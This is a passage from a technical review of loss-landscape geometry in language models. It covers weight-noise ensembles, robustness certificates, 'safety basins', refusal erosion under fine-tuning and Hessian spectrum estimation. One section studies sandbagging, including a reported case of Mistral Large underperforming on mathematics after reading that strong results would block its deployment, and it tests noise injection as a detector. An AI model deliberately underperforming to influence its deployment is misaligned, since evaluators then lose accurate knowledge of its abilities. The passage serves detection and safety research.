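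Chance can produce some of this density if the test is short. Suppose noise changes 20 of 200 answers, and each change is as likely to correct a wrong answer as to spoil a right one. About one perturbation in 50 would raise the score by at least 5 percentage points by luck. It is also odd that Chen and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 lost about half its programming score at α = 0.005, the noise size at which Gan and Isola found so many improvements. The difference in tasks may explain part of the discrepancy.

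Gan and Isola turned the finding into a training method, RandOpt:

1. Draw N random seeds, and give each a noise size from a short list. A seed is enough to recreate its perturbation later.
2. Score each perturbed model on a small set of examples from the task.
3. Keep the best K models.
4. For a new question, let all K models answer and take the majority vote.

With N = 5,000 and K = 50, RandOpt mostly matched or outperformed standard reinforcement learning methods that used the same amount of training computation. But RandOpt takes a vote over 50 answers per question, and the standard methods also improve with voting. The best single perturbation did much worse than the vote. For a 3-billion-parameter model on school mathematics, 19.0 percentage points of the gain were superficial, coming from answers that the original model had got right but in the wrong format, and 12.3 came from problems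 that it had got wrong.

### Whether the weights are needed for these gains

In *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026), Dufour, Gardès and colleagues reproduced RandOpt's gains and then removed parts of the method. On Countdown, a puzzle about reaching a target number, the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-3 model scored 66.6% without noise and 90.8% with RandOpt. Perturbing a single block of layers recovered much of the improvement, and perturbing just one component within the first block recovered at least 85% of it.

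They then left the weights unchanged. Each member of the ensemble was the same model with a fixed random number added to the logit of every token. (Logits are the scores that the model turns into probabilities.) Selection and voting worked as before. With 5,000 draws for each method, weight noise and logit noise were statistically indistinguishable on 22 of 28 combinations of model and task, and each was significantly better on three.

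A first-order expansion helps explain this. Small weight noise δ changes the logits by about Jδ, where J contains the derivatives of the logits with respect to the weights. This shift depends on the input, whereas Dufour and colleagues' random bias is the same for every input. Since the constant bias works about as well, the gains don't require a nearby network with better reasoning. Ordinary random sampling of answers with a vote reached 92.1% on Countdown, compared with 91.7% for RandOpt. On a chemistry task it reached only 36.3%, compared with 42.6% for RandOpt, so choosing the best members helped there.

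Dufour and colleagues acknowledge that useful structure may still exist around pretrained weights, but their results undermine the use of RandOpt's success as evidence for that structure. The results are less directly relevant to the solution density, which is calculated by counting individual perturbed models before any vote.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models*, also attribute thickets to constant shifts, but inside the network. They trained one vector per layer and added it to the network's internal signals for every input. This raised average accuracy across 17 tasks and 18 models from 0.620 to 0.746. LoRA, a common fine-tuning method with over a hundred times as many trainable numbers, reached 0.745. They argue that the base model already has the abilities, and that random weight noise sometimes produces a shift that brings one out.

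### Small changes during training

All the tests so far add noise to a finished network and measure it immediately. In *Hidden Sensitivity in LLM Pre-training* (2026), Liu, Xie and colleagues instead added noise partway through training. They made two copies of a 76.8-million-parameter language model, perturbed the weights of one by a nominal 10⁻⁵, and continued training both on identical batches of text. After 200 steps, the two copies disagreed about the most probable next token in 35.7% of contexts, and only 0.8% of their greedily generated texts were identical. Their validation loss (the loss on text kept out of training) was nearly the same.

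To first order, each training step multiplies the difference between the copies by a matrix of derivatives, so the difference can grow exponentially. If it grew by 5% per step, it would be about 17,000 times as large after 200 steps. The AdamW optimizer contributes to this growth because it keeps running averages of past gradients. Perturbing those averages instead of the weights had similar effects.

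The effect of the perturbation depended heavily on its timing. At step 2,000, it changed 28 of 200 answers on a test of everyday physical reasoning, though accuracy stayed at 56.0%. The same perturbation at step 4,000 changed no answers. Two other training runs also had sensitive and stable points, but at different steps. In a 1.5-billion-parameter OLMo model, the average effect was much smaller, with about 2.3% of top predictions changed.

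These figures describe the training process, so they do not contradict the flat basins. Flipping a nearly tied prediction barely changes the loss, and flips from right to wrong and from wrong to right cancel out in the accuracy, as they do in quantized models. Training also changes the tiny random difference between the copies' weights. By the end of the 200 steps, that difference can be much larger and point in directions that affect the network's behavior.

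### Guarantees against the worst perturbation

Even a gradient search may fail to find the worst direction. A certificate is a proof that no perturbation below a given size can change the result. Tsai and colleagues derived an early form for networks made of fully connected layers with ReLU or similar units. If no weight in a hidden layer moves by more than ε, the margin between classes i and j changes by at most

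ε × ‖z‖₁ × R₁ × R₂ × … × R_k × ‖wᵢ − wⱼ‖₁.

Here ‖z‖₁ is the sum of the absolute inputs to the perturbed layer. There is one R for each of the k later hidden layers, equal to the largest sum of absolute weights leading into any unit in that layer. The last factor is the sum of the absolute differences between the final layer's weights for the two classes.

The proof bounds the error layer by layer. Each unit in the perturbed layer changes by at most ε‖z‖₁, and ReLU cannot enlarge a change. Each later layer can multiply the largest change by at most its R, and the final layer converts the result into a change in margin. If every layer is perturbed, the bound is a sum of such terms, with the layer inputs enlarged to allow for the earlier perturbations.

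The bound quickly becomes useless as depth increases. If ε = 0.001, the inputs add up to 100, two later layers each have R = 5, and the last factor is 4, then the margin can change by at most 0.001 × 100 × 25 × 4 = 10, which is already larger than many margins. With 20 later layers, the bound would be about 4 × 10¹³. The bound assumes that the errors in every layer combine in the most harmful way, which real perturbations may never do.

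Tsai and colleagues tested their theory on small networks, mainly a four-layer one for recognizing handwritten digits. During training, they penalized both the bound and large weights. When they used gradients to attack the trained network's weights, its accuracy, averaged over attack sizes, was about twice that of an ordinarily trained network. It also lost a third as much accuracy as the ordinary network when they rounded the weights to 2 bits.

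Chen and colleagues apply a different certificate, randomized smoothing, which researchers originally developed to protect classifiers against deliberate changes to their inputs. It does not depend on the number of layers, and it covers the average score of noisy copies of the network instead of the score of the network itself. If copies with noise σ score p on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, then after any shift Δ of the central weights they still score at least

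Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − |Δ|/σ ),

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is below t. The guarantee holds for every direction, including the worst. It works because averaging over noise smooths out any cliff: a small shift of the centre leaves the cloud of noisy copies almost where it was.

The certified distance is very short, however. Chen and colleagues use σ = 0.003 and p = 0.9 for Qwen2.5-7B on safety. With these values, the noise has a length of about 251, but the guaranteed score falls to 0.5 at |Δ| = 0.0038. The smallest fine-tuning update they measured had a length of 0.071, so all of their fine-tuned models lie outside the guarantee.

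This is the largest distance that can be proved without further assumptions about the network. Suppose the score is 1 on one side of a flat boundary in weight space and 0 on the other. Moving the weights straight towards the boundary then lowers the average score by exactly the amount the formula allows. The certified distance is a small multiple of σ regardless of the number of weights, d, while the length of the noise grows as σ√d. For a model with 7 billion weights, the noise is therefore tens of thousands of times as long as the certified distance.

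## Whether safety behaviour survives changes to the weights

To apply the noise test to a chat model's refusals of harmful requests, one replaces accuracy with the attack success rate, the share of harmful prompts the model fails to refuse (zero is best).

A refusal is harder to score than a multiple-choice answer. The quickest method is to search each reply for typical refusal phrases and count every reply without one as a success for the attacker. This counts gibberish from a badly damaged model as compliance, even though the reply is useless. The search can also mistake other text for a refusal. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, found that a Llama 2 model without safety training sometimes repeated the safety instructions in its prompt, which the search counted as a refusal.

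### The safety basin

Peng and colleagues introduced the term "safety basin" after testing chat versions of Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral and Vicuna, each with 7 or 8 billion weights. They drew a random Gaussian direction d and rescaled its part in each layer i to the length of that layer's weights:

d̂ᵢ = (dᵢ / ‖dᵢ‖) × ‖θᵢ‖

They then tested the model with weights θ + αd̂ for α from −0.5 to 0.5, using 80 harmful prompts. At α = 0.25, the typical noise on a weight is a quarter the size of a typical weight in its layer.

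All four models kept refusing harmful requests in a region around the trained weights, but stopped almost immediately outside it. Peng and colleagues compare the change to a step function, but they divided the range into only 20 steps, so their plots cannot show how steep the drop is within a single step of 0.05. The region also appeared when a separate safety classifier judged the replies, and it was wider for Llama 2 13B than for Llama 2 7B.

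Gibberish accounts for part of the apparent loss of safety, but only near the edges of the plots. Llama 2 wrote fluently up to about |α| = 0.4. In one example, the copy at α = −0.25 solved a simple arithmetic problem and complied with a request about computer viruses, while the copy at α = +0.25 refused the request but failed the arithmetic. Noise can therefore damage either refusals or other abilities first, even along a single random line.

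Peng and colleagues thought that the basin shape was unique to safety, but Chen and colleagues later found basins for other abilities too. *Noise Injection Systemically Degrades Large Language Model Safety Guardrails* (2025) describes a related test that adds noise to the model's internal signals instead of its weights. This noise changes every time the model runs, while a change to the weights stays the same for a whole conversation.

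### What the VISAGE score averages

To compare models, Peng and colleagues defined a score called VISAGE:

VISAGE = average over α of [ S_max − S(α) ], subject to S(α) < S_max

Here S(α) is the attack success rate in percent, S_max is 100, and α is uniformly distributed between −0.5 and 0.5. The score is averaged over three random directions because, with Llama 2, three gave nearly the same average as eight. A model that refuses everything at every α would score 100. Llama 2 scored 85.32.

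The condition after the comma matters because it could make the score independent of a basin's width. Suppose a model refuses everything when |α| is below 0.2 and nothing beyond that. Its average over the whole range is 40, and a basin half as wide would give 20. But if the condition removes the points where every attack succeeds, both basins score 100. Peng and colleagues describe VISAGE as an average depth and leave width to future work, which fits removing those points. Later papers use it as a measure of width or volume, which makes sense only if those points are kept. Even then it isn't really a volume, because it gives every distance equal weight, while nearly all the volume of a high-dimensional region is near its edge.

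The score also depends on the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation. With the weights unchanged, removing the default prompt lowered an early Mistral model's score from 74.11 to 20.78, and replacing it with Llama 2's raised the score to 85.66.

### Wide in one direction, narrow in another

Moving the weights in random directions shows only what the basin is like on average. In *AsFT*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared two specific directions. The alignment direction is the difference between the weights of a safety-trained model and those of its counterpart without safety training. The harmful direction is the one in which training on harmful examples moves the weights. For each direction, they estimated the largest relative step at which the model still met a safety threshold.

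| Model | Alignment direction | Harmful direction | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 0.1287 | 0.0099 | 13 |
| Qwen 2 | 0.6594 | 0.0149 | 44 |
| Gemma 2 | 0.3069 | 0.0046 | 67 |

They call this a narrow safety basin and conclude that moving perpendicular to the alignment direction is dangerous. The table does not support such a general conclusion. In a space with 7 billion dimensions, a random direction is also almost perpendicular to the alignment direction, and Peng and colleagues found wide basins along random directions. Harmful directions must therefore be a small minority of the perpendicular ones. The alignment direction is not safe at every distance either, since following it backwards leads to the model without safety training.

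Yang and colleagues also report that the harmful direction had a cosine of about 0.0006 with the alignment direction, compared with 0.0085 for random directions. They take the smaller value as evidence that alignment gives the space a special structure. But a random direction in 7 billion dimensions typically has a cosine of about 0.00001, so the reported figures probably describe smaller blocks of weights, and the difference between them is hard to interpret.

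Their training method, AsFT, penalizes the squared length of the part of the weight update perpendicular to the alignment direction. After they used it to fine-tune Llama 2 on four ordinary tasks with some harmful examples mixed in, an average of 6.9% of the model's replies to harmful prompts were unsafe, compared with 35.5% after standard fine-tuning. Penalizing the part along the alignment direction instead didn't help.

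This could be because the direction matters, or because the penalty keeps the whole update small. If the alignment direction is a single vector, nearly all of the update is perpendicular to it, so penalizing the parallel part leaves almost everything free to change. The better version of Lisa, a rival method that also limits how far the weights drift, reduced unsafe replies to 10.8%, so keeping updates small may account for much of the benefit.

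### VISAGE as a test of repairs

Even harmless training data can weaken refusals. Bach, Nguyen-Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on a general set of 15,000 instructions and answers. The share of test prompts that drew a harmful reply rose from 0% to 24.7%. Their repair changes the weights by

Δθ = H⁻¹g,

where g is the gradient of the loss on harmful text and H is the Hessian of the loss on examples that the model should still handle well. A step along g makes harmful text less likely. Multiplying by H⁻¹ divides the step along each eigenvector by the curvature there, so most of the movement is in directions that barely affect the useful examples. In practice they estimate H⁻¹ roughly, and only for the small set of weights that LoRA trains.

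They used VISAGE to check whether the restored refusals withstood random noise:

| Method | VISAGE | Harmful replies without noise |
|---|---|---|
| Curvature-aware repair | 56.1 | 1.5% |
| SaLoRA | 32.1 | 3.4% |
| Vaccine | 28.8 | 19.3% |
| Ordinary LoRA | 21.1 | 24.7% |

SaLoRA and Vaccine are earlier methods for protecting refusals during fine-tuning. The methods rank in the same order in both columns, but the noise test still adds information, because the repaired model and the SaLoRA model behaved almost equally well without noise, yet their VISAGE scores differ by 24 points. A high VISAGE score does not mean that a model resists other kinds of attack. When Bach and colleagues applied the repair to Llama 3.1 and attacked it through its input, 63.0% of the attacks succeeded, compared with 78.4% for ordinary LoRA and 47.4% for the original model.

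In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) also used VISAGE, averaged over 100 random directions, to compare ways of selecting training examples. Qwen2.5-7B scored 78.5 before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning on 3,000 harmless examples, its score fell to 48.8 with the examples that produced the largest gradients, 57.0 with a random selection and 65.5 with examples whose gradients were near the median length. The attack success rate without noise rose from 2.1% to 18.4%, 12.7% and 5.8% respectively. The three selections ranked in the same order for Llama 3.1.

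The 57.0 in this experiment is not comparable with the 21.1 for ordinary LoRA in the 2025 paper, although both are for Qwen2.5-7B trained on the same collection of instructions. The amount and method of training differed, and the 2026 paper sets the range of α separately for each model. The range alone can change the score greatly. In the earlier example of a basin that ends at |α| = 0.2, halving the range from 0.5 to 0.25 would raise the whole-range average from 40 to 80.

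### Why a wide basin does not make a model safe

Small amounts of targeted fine-tuning can remove most of a chat model's refusals. Peng and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 and Vicuna this way, starting from VISAGE scores of 85.32 and 73.26. After fine-tuning, the attack success rates on 520 prompts were 85.2% for Llama 2 and 89.2% for Vicuna.

The paper argues that VISAGE predicts the risk of fine-tuning, because the model with the higher score remained slightly safer. But the comparison involves only two models, and a difference of four percentage points matters little when both have lost most of their refusals. The score is also uncertain by about that much, since the paper elsewhere gives Vicuna a score of 77.37.

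A model could have a VISAGE score close to 100 even if a very short step in one particular direction would make it unsafe, because the score is based on random steps, which almost never go in that direction. The score therefore cannot set a lower limit on the distance to the nearest unsafe weights.

Peng and colleagues had the same problem when plotting the path of fine-tuning. A random direction would have shown almost none of the movement, so they had to use the line between the original and the fine-tuned weights, a direction known only after fine-tuning. VISAGE is better suited to damage that has no target, such as noise in a chip.

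### Noise as a test for deliberate underperformance

Adding random noise to a model's weights might also expose unwanted behaviour such as sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test, for example to hide a dangerous ability. Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024) proposed this method in *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*. They reasoned that noise should never substantially improve a model that is already performing as well as it can. In a sandbagging model, noise may sometimes disrupt whatever causes the underperformance while leaving enough of the ability intact for the score to rise.

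Both assumptions can fail. Gan and Isola's results suggest that noise can improve an honest model too. In Peng and colleagues' example, one noisy copy of Llama 2 lost its ability to do arithmetic before it stopped refusing requests.

For each model and benchmark, Tice and colleagues increased σ from 0 to 0.01 in steps of 0.0001, with five random seeds. They then calculated an improvement ratio:

φ = (highest accuracy of any noisy copy) / (accuracy without noise)

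Because φ uses the best of about 500 noisy copies, luck alone can push it above 1. Honest models had average ratios between 1.00 and 1.14. Models told in their prompt to answer incorrectly had ratios between 1.18 and 10.3. A classifier that used only φ was right 96.2% of the time on models left out of its training. Tice and colleagues also tested two password-locked models, which their developers had trained to do badly unless the prompt contained a password, and found ratios of 3.1 and 5.0.

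The most realistic case involved Mistral Large, a 120-billion-parameter model. While working through some files, it read in a note that it would not be deployed if it did too well at mathematics. Nobody told it to underperform, but it scored 66.6% on 30 school problems and often mentioned the note in its written reasoning. Two copies with noise added to their weights answered all 30 correctly and did not comment on the incentive. This was one small experiment, and the noise may simply have made the model less likely to take the note into account.

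Some of the large ratios may not reflect recovered ability. A model that avoids the correct answers to four-option questions can score far below the 25% expected from guessing. If it starts at 10%, noise that only makes its answers random raises its score to about 25%, a ratio of 2.5. Guessing cannot explain the results on mathematics problems without answer options, where the ratios for the smaller models ranged from 1.8 to 5.0.

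The opposite difficulty arises when a model hides only part of its ability. If it scores 70% when it could score 80%, recovering all of its hidden ability gives a ratio of only 1.14, the same as the largest average ratio for honest models.

An independent test gave much weaker results. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) had one team build sandbagging and honest models and another team try to tell them apart. After this contest, when everyone knew which models were which, they added noise to the weights of two password-locked models made from the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3. The average ratio was 1.094 on tasks where the models sandbagged and 1.038 where they performed well. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.018), but the spreads were 0.116 and 0.076, so the two groups overlapped heavily. If both spreads are standard deviations of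 normal distributions, a random sandbagging case would have a higher ratio than a random case from the other group only about two times in three.

Taylor and colleagues concluded that the method is unreliable and cannot distinguish a sandbagging model from an honest one that would improve with a better prompt or more training. Models they had only prompted to sandbag typically had ratios of about 2, much as Tice and colleagues found. The two groups therefore disagree mainly about models trained to underperform. One of the two such models in the contest had learned to imitate a weaker model's output probabilities, so its mistakes looked like ordinary ones.

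Training on a single correct demonstration of a task reliably restored both models' full performance on that task, whereas adding random noise to the weights did so only sometimes. The training also improved some honest models, so it worked better for removing sandbagging than for detecting it.

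## Measuring the curvature of the loss at large scale

If researchers knew the Hessian of a trained network, they could predict how any small enough perturbation changes the loss. But for a model with 7 billion weights, the Hessian has 4.9 × 10¹⁹ entries, which would fill about 200 million terabytes at four bytes each. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (2025) notes that the number of operations needed to compute all the eigenvalues directly grows as the cube of the number of weights. For 7 billion weights, the computation would take about 10,000 years at 10¹⁸ operations per second. Practical methods multiply the Hessian by vectors without storing the full matrix, then estimate the curvature from the results.

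### Hessian-vector products

The product Hv is the rate at which the gradient g changes in the direction v. Like the gradient, it is a list of d numbers. Software that calculates g by automatic differentiation can also calculate Hv, by differentiating the single number g·v with v held fixed. This takes about as much computation as calculating a few gradients. Granziol and Juarev (2026), in *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale*, trace fast products of this kind to a 1994 paper by Barak Pearlmutter.

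This approach needs second derivatives, which the fastest code for language models often cannot supply. Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics*, give the example of Flash Attention, a popular program for one of the main operations in these models. Granziol and Juarev avoid the problem by using ordinary gradients at two nearby points:

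Hv ≈ [g(θ + εv) − g(θ − εv)] / 2ε

On eight GPUs, one such product for a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model took 22 seconds with a batch of 80.

If the step ε is too large, the curvature changes between the two points, which causes an error proportional to ε². If it is too small, the two gradients are nearly equal and rounding errors, which grow as 1/ε, dominate. Granziol and Juarev tested this on Pythia-160M, a small language model. With ε between 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻³, a few large eigenvalues stood out clearly. At 10⁻⁵ and at 10⁻², the spectrum (the full set of eigenvalues) looked like that of a random matrix, so a badly chosen step can give a plausible but false result.

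### The largest eigenvalue and the trace

Power iteration finds the eigenvalue with the largest absolute value. It starts with a random vector v of length 1, replaces it with Hv, rescales the result to length 1, and repeats. Each multiplication scales the component of v along eigenvector i by λᵢ, so the component with the largest |λᵢ| comes to dominate, and vᵀHv approaches that eigenvalue.

In the million-weight example with ten eigenvalues of 100 and the rest at 0.001, a random vector of length 1 has a component of length about 0.003 in the ten steep directions. Multiplying the vector by the Hessian H once makes that component about 300 times as long as the rest. Real spectra have smaller gaps, and Kalra and colleagues warn that methods like power iteration can take hundreds of multiplications and sometimes fail to converge. If the most negative eigenvalue is larger in size than λmax, power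 iteration finds it instead of λmax. Computing Hv + cv instead of Hv raises every eigenvalue by c, so a large enough constant c makes λmax the largest in size.

The trace is easier. Hutchinson's estimator draws a vector v whose entries are +1 or −1 at random and calculates

vᵀHv = Σᵢ Hᵢᵢvᵢ² + 2 Σ_{i<j} Hᵢⱼvᵢvⱼ.

Every vᵢ² equals 1, so the first sum is exactly the trace. Each product vᵢvⱼ is equally likely to be +1 or −1, so the second sum averages to zero. These products are uncorrelated and have variance 1, which makes the variance of the estimate 4 Σ_{i<j} Hᵢⱼ².

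For a Hessian with 4 and 2 on the diagonal and 1 in both other places, the estimate is 8 when the two signs agree and 4 when they differ. Its average is 6, the true trace, and its variance is 4, as the formula predicts. Averaging m draws divides the variance by m. In the million-weight example, the standard deviation of a single draw is at most 22% of the trace, and averaging 100 draws reduces that bound to 2.2%. The relative error can be much larger if large positive and negative eigenvalues nearly cancel in the trace.

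*Momentum Streams for Optimizer-Inspired Transformers* (Gai, Huang and Wu, 2026) applied both methods to language models with 124 to 163 million weights. A standard model with 124 million weights had an average eigenvalue of 0.000316, so its trace was about 39,000. Gaussian noise with σ = 0.001 on every weight should therefore raise its loss by about ½ × 10⁻⁶ × 39,000 ≈ 0.02 nats.

A redesigned model with 163 million weights had an average eigenvalue of 0.000142. Gai and colleagues describe it as roughly 2.2 times flatter, which is right for random steps of equal length. For equal noise on each weight, the relevant measure is the trace, which is about 23,000 for the redesigned model, making it only 1.7 times flatter.

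### The Lanczos method

The Lanczos method estimates the whole spectrum:

1. Start with a random vector q₁ of length 1.
2. Multiply the latest vector qⱼ by H and record αⱼ = qⱼᵀHqⱼ.
3. Subtract from Hqⱼ its components along all the earlier vectors and qⱼ itself. Record the length of what remains as βⱼ, and rescale it to length 1 to get the next vector.
4. After m rounds, form a small m-by-m matrix with the α values on its diagonal and the β values on either side of it, and calculate its eigenvalues.

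The small matrix describes how H acts within the space that the m vectors span. Its eigenvalues approximate the extreme eigenvalues of H first, and each of the others represents a group of H's eigenvalues. The squared first entry of the small matrix's corresponding eigenvector gives the group's share of q₁. Because q₁ is random, this share approximates the fraction of H's eigenvalues in the group. In a model with 168 million weights, a share of 0.0001 represents about 17,000 eigenvalues.

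In *A Defense of the Quadratic Model*, Meterez, Nair and colleagues (2026) give a rule of thumb that m steps can resolve eigenvalues down to about λmax/m², where λmax is the largest eigenvalue. By this rule, the 1,200 steps they ran on a model of this size can resolve eigenvalues about 1.4 million times smaller than λmax, while ten steps reach only a hundredth of λmax.

Memory limits the number of steps. Rounding errors make the vectors less perpendicular to each other, which produces ghost eigenvalues, or false copies of real ones. Preventing this requires storing every vector and repeatedly subtracting its component from each new one. Meterez and colleagues needed about 750 gigabytes across 16 GPUs to do this, and the same procedure would need about 34 terabytes for a 7-billion-weight model. *HessFormer* (2025) estimated the spectrum of a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model but could not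 go beyond ten steps because of ghost eigenvalues.

### What the Gauss-Newton matrix leaves out

The generalized Gauss-Newton matrix G, which equals the Fisher matrix for the usual losses, does not require second derivatives of the network. To calculate Gv, one computes how a small step along v changes the outputs, multiplies this change by the curvature of the loss with respect to the outputs, and passes the result backwards through the network as in an ordinary gradient calculation. G has no negative eigenvalues, so it suits methods that need a bowl-shaped approximation of the loss.

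The Gauss-Newton matrix G omits the curvature of the network's outputs, which the Hessian H includes in proportion to the remaining errors. Suppose a model predicts the number 1 as the product of two weights, uv, with loss ½(uv − 1)². At u = v = 0, G is zero, so the loss appears flat in every direction. H has eigenvalues +1 and −1, and the negative eigenvalue corresponds to increasing both weights equally, which improves the prediction.

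Many methods simplify further by keeping only the curvature within each layer and setting the entries that link different layers to zero. Granziol and Juarev tested this on a Qwen model with about 0.6 billion weights, split into 28 blocks. For a random vector v, the simplified version of Hv in a block had an error 94% as long as the true value, and the cosine between the two versions was 0.31. Each block is linked to 27 others, so links about half as strong as the curvature within a block would together produce roughly this error.

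Their result for a 1.3-billion-parameter coding model is harder to accept. The cosine between the simplified and full vectors averaged 0.004, which they attribute to strong coupling between layers. But the contributions from other layers average zero for a random v, so the two vectors should still share a substantial component. The reported error implies that the simplified vector was about 0.7 times as long as the full one, so the cosine should be near 0.7. Numerical noise in the products would explain the near-zero value better than coupling does.

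### Spectra of trained networks

For small networks, Sagun and colleagues (2016 and 2017) calculated the eigenvalues exactly. Ghorbani and colleagues (2019) and Vardan Papyan (2018 to 2020) later used the Lanczos method on larger image classifiers. These researchers found a great many eigenvalues near zero and a few large outliers. In the image classifiers, there were about as many outliers as classes.

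Meterez and colleagues studied a language model trained on 3 billion tokens and found that the large eigenvalues often formed a separate group about as large as the model's vocabulary of 8,192 tokens. Their eigenvectors lay mostly in the last layer, which converts internal signals into token scores. This fits the earlier results, because each token is a class the model can predict.

Below this group, the eigenvalues fell as a power of their rank i, roughly as i^−0.96 for G and i^−0.65 for H. Their eigenvectors were spread over all the layers. A power law has no natural boundary between steep and flat directions, so any count of flat directions depends on the chosen cut-off. For G, lowering the cut-off tenfold puts about eleven times as many eigenvalues above it.

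The Hessian also had negative eigenvalues, even at the end of training. They were especially large after a rescaling that describes training with Adam, which divides each weight's update by the typical size of its recent gradients. With the largest batches, the negative eigenvalues of this rescaled matrix were considerably larger in magnitude than the positive ones. Meterez and colleagues suspect that the cause is units that are almost never active. The recent gradients of these units are close to zero, so the rescaling divides by very small numbers. Eigenvalues inflated in this way do not mean that ordinary noise on the weights would have such large effects.

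There is less evidence for much larger models. Granziol and Juarev published a spectrum for OpenAI's 120-billion-parameter open-weight model, based on ten Lanczos steps and short passages of text, which they call "only indicative". It shows very large negative eigenvalues. They saw no obvious signs of rounding error, but their step size, ε = 10⁻⁴, is worryingly small. Along a direction of length 1, it changes each of the 120 billion weights by about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰, which is less than the average change of 8 × 10⁻¹⁰ at which their test on the 160-million-parameter model failed. Ordinary 32-bit numbers near 0.02 are about 2 × 10⁻⁹ apart, so adding such a small change to a weight of that size usually leaves it unchanged.

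### Critical sharpness

Kalra and colleagues propose a substitute for λmax that needs no Hessian-vector products. It uses the direction in which the optimizer would next move the weights, Δθ, and finds the critical learning rate η_c, the smallest multiple of Δθ that makes the loss higher than it is now:

1. Evaluate the loss at θ − ηΔθ for an initial guess η.
2. Double or halve η until the loss crosses its current value, which gives an upper and a lower limit for η_c.
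3. Repeatedly test the midpoint until the two limits are within about 6% of each other.

Critical sharpness is λ_c = 2/η_c. Testing a candidate value of η_c takes one forward pass, which runs the model without calculating gradients. Five or six passes are usually enough to find η_c if the search starts from the previous value.

The factor of 2 comes from the quadratic approximation. Along the update direction, the loss first falls because of the slope and then rises because of the curvature, returning to its starting value at η = 2(Δθ·g)/(ΔθᵀHΔθ). For plain gradient descent, where Δθ = g, this gives

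λ_c ≈ gᵀHg / gᵀg = Σcᵢ²λᵢ / Σcᵢ²,

where cᵢ is the component of the gradient along eigenvector i. Critical sharpness is therefore an average of the eigenvalues, weighted towards the directions in which the gradient is large. It equals λmax only if the gradient points along the steepest direction. In the two-weight model, whose eigenvalues are 4 and 0.0004, a gradient with equal components along both eigenvectors gives a value of about 2, half of λmax.

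Kalra and colleagues compared critical sharpness with directly calculated sharpness in small image classifiers and in language models with about 100 million weights. Critical sharpness followed the main trends, but they did not quantify the overall agreement. When they trained the classifiers on all the images at once, λmax rose steadily from early on, while critical sharpness stayed nearly constant and then jumped. They cite earlier work that found critical learning rates as high as 40/λmax, which would make λ_c only a twentieth of λmax.

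The largest model they tested was the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2. They measured only λ_c on it, so how closely λ_c matches λmax at that size is unknown. They also used batches 60 times smaller than those in the original training and had to reconstruct the optimizer's running averages.

A variant measures how large an update for one task can be before the loss on another task rises. When the updates for OLMo-2 came mostly from mathematical text, the sharpness for its original training text was about ten times as high as for the other tasks. The model's general abilities were therefore much less robust to these updates than to updates from a mixture. A mixture with about 70% original text allowed the largest steps before the loss on any task rose. In training runs, about 60% original text gave the best balance between improving at mathematics and keeping general knowledge.

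### Curvature during training

The learning rate limits how sharply the loss can curve around a network's weights. Gradient descent with learning rate η multiplies the distance from a minimum along eigenvector i by 1 − ηλᵢ at each step. If λᵢ is greater than 2/η, this factor is below −1, and the weights overshoot the minimum by more at each step. In many networks, λmax rises during training until it reaches about 2/η and then hovers there, which researchers call the edge of stability. The final λmax can therefore depend on the learning rate as much as on the data or the network's design.

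In *How Does Local Landscape Geometry Evolve in Language Model Pre-Training?*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) tracked the largest eigenvalues in language models with 93 to 530 million weights. The eigenvalues were very small before training, jumped after the first update, and then fell quickly. Plots of the loss along a fixed random direction also widened. This would explain why developers raise the learning rate gradually at the start, because a high rate is unstable while the curvature is still large.

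In OLMo-2, Kalra and colleagues found the same early fall in curvature, then a rise for the rest of training. The learning rate fell throughout the rise, which raised the limit of 2/η. Zhou and colleagues mostly kept the learning rate constant after the initial increase, so the two studies don't contradict each other.

Later in training, Zhou and colleagues found that small batches led to wider basins and large batches to deeper ones with lower loss. They explain this with a model in which training tends to settle where

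L(θ*) + (τ/2) log det H(θ*)

is small. Here θ* is a minimum, det H is the product of the eigenvalues there, and τ measures the noise in the updates, which is proportional to the learning rate divided by the batch size. More noise gives more weight to flatness.

One experiment supports the role of the ratio of learning rate to batch size. Dividing the learning rate by 16, multiplying the batch size by 16, or doing both by a factor of 4 gave nearly identical loss curves. The comparison of basin widths is less clear because every model trained for the same number of steps. The model with the largest batches saw about 160 billion tokens and the one with the smallest saw 10 billion, so the difference in width could partly reflect the amount of training. The theory also assumes that every eigenvalue is positive, but the measured spectra include some that are not.

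### Where curvature measurements break down

Every Hessian estimate uses a sample of data, and the largest eigenvalue, λmax, is higher on average for a small batch than for the full dataset. Suppose one example has curvature 4 along the first weight only, and another has curvature 4 along the second only. Each example's Hessian has λmax = 4, but their average has λmax = 2. The trace has no such bias, because the trace of an average is the average of the traces.

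Small batches also create false flat directions. With the usual classification loss, each image in a ten-class problem contributes at most nine nonzero eigenvalues to G. A batch of 100 images therefore gives G at most 900 nonzero eigenvalues, even if the network has millions of weights.

Modest samples of data seem to be enough to measure the curvature of a language model's loss. *WinQ* (2026), a method for training models with rounded weights, estimated spectra from 200,000 tokens. Meterez and colleagues used 10 million and found no significant difference with 100 million. Granziol and Juarev saw little change in Pythia-160M's spectrum when they used 30 times as much data.

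The smallest eigenvalues are harder to measure. Meterez and colleagues compared spectra up to about rank 10 million, but their model has 168 million eigenvalues. The unresolved eigenvalues barely affect the worst-case rise in loss, but they greatly affect uncertainty estimates such as the Laplace approximation, which uses curvature to estimate the spread of plausible weights. With 3 billion independent training examples and a prior variance of 1, an eigenvalue of 10⁻⁸ gives a posterior variance of 0.03, while an eigenvalue of 10⁻¹⁰ gives 0.77.

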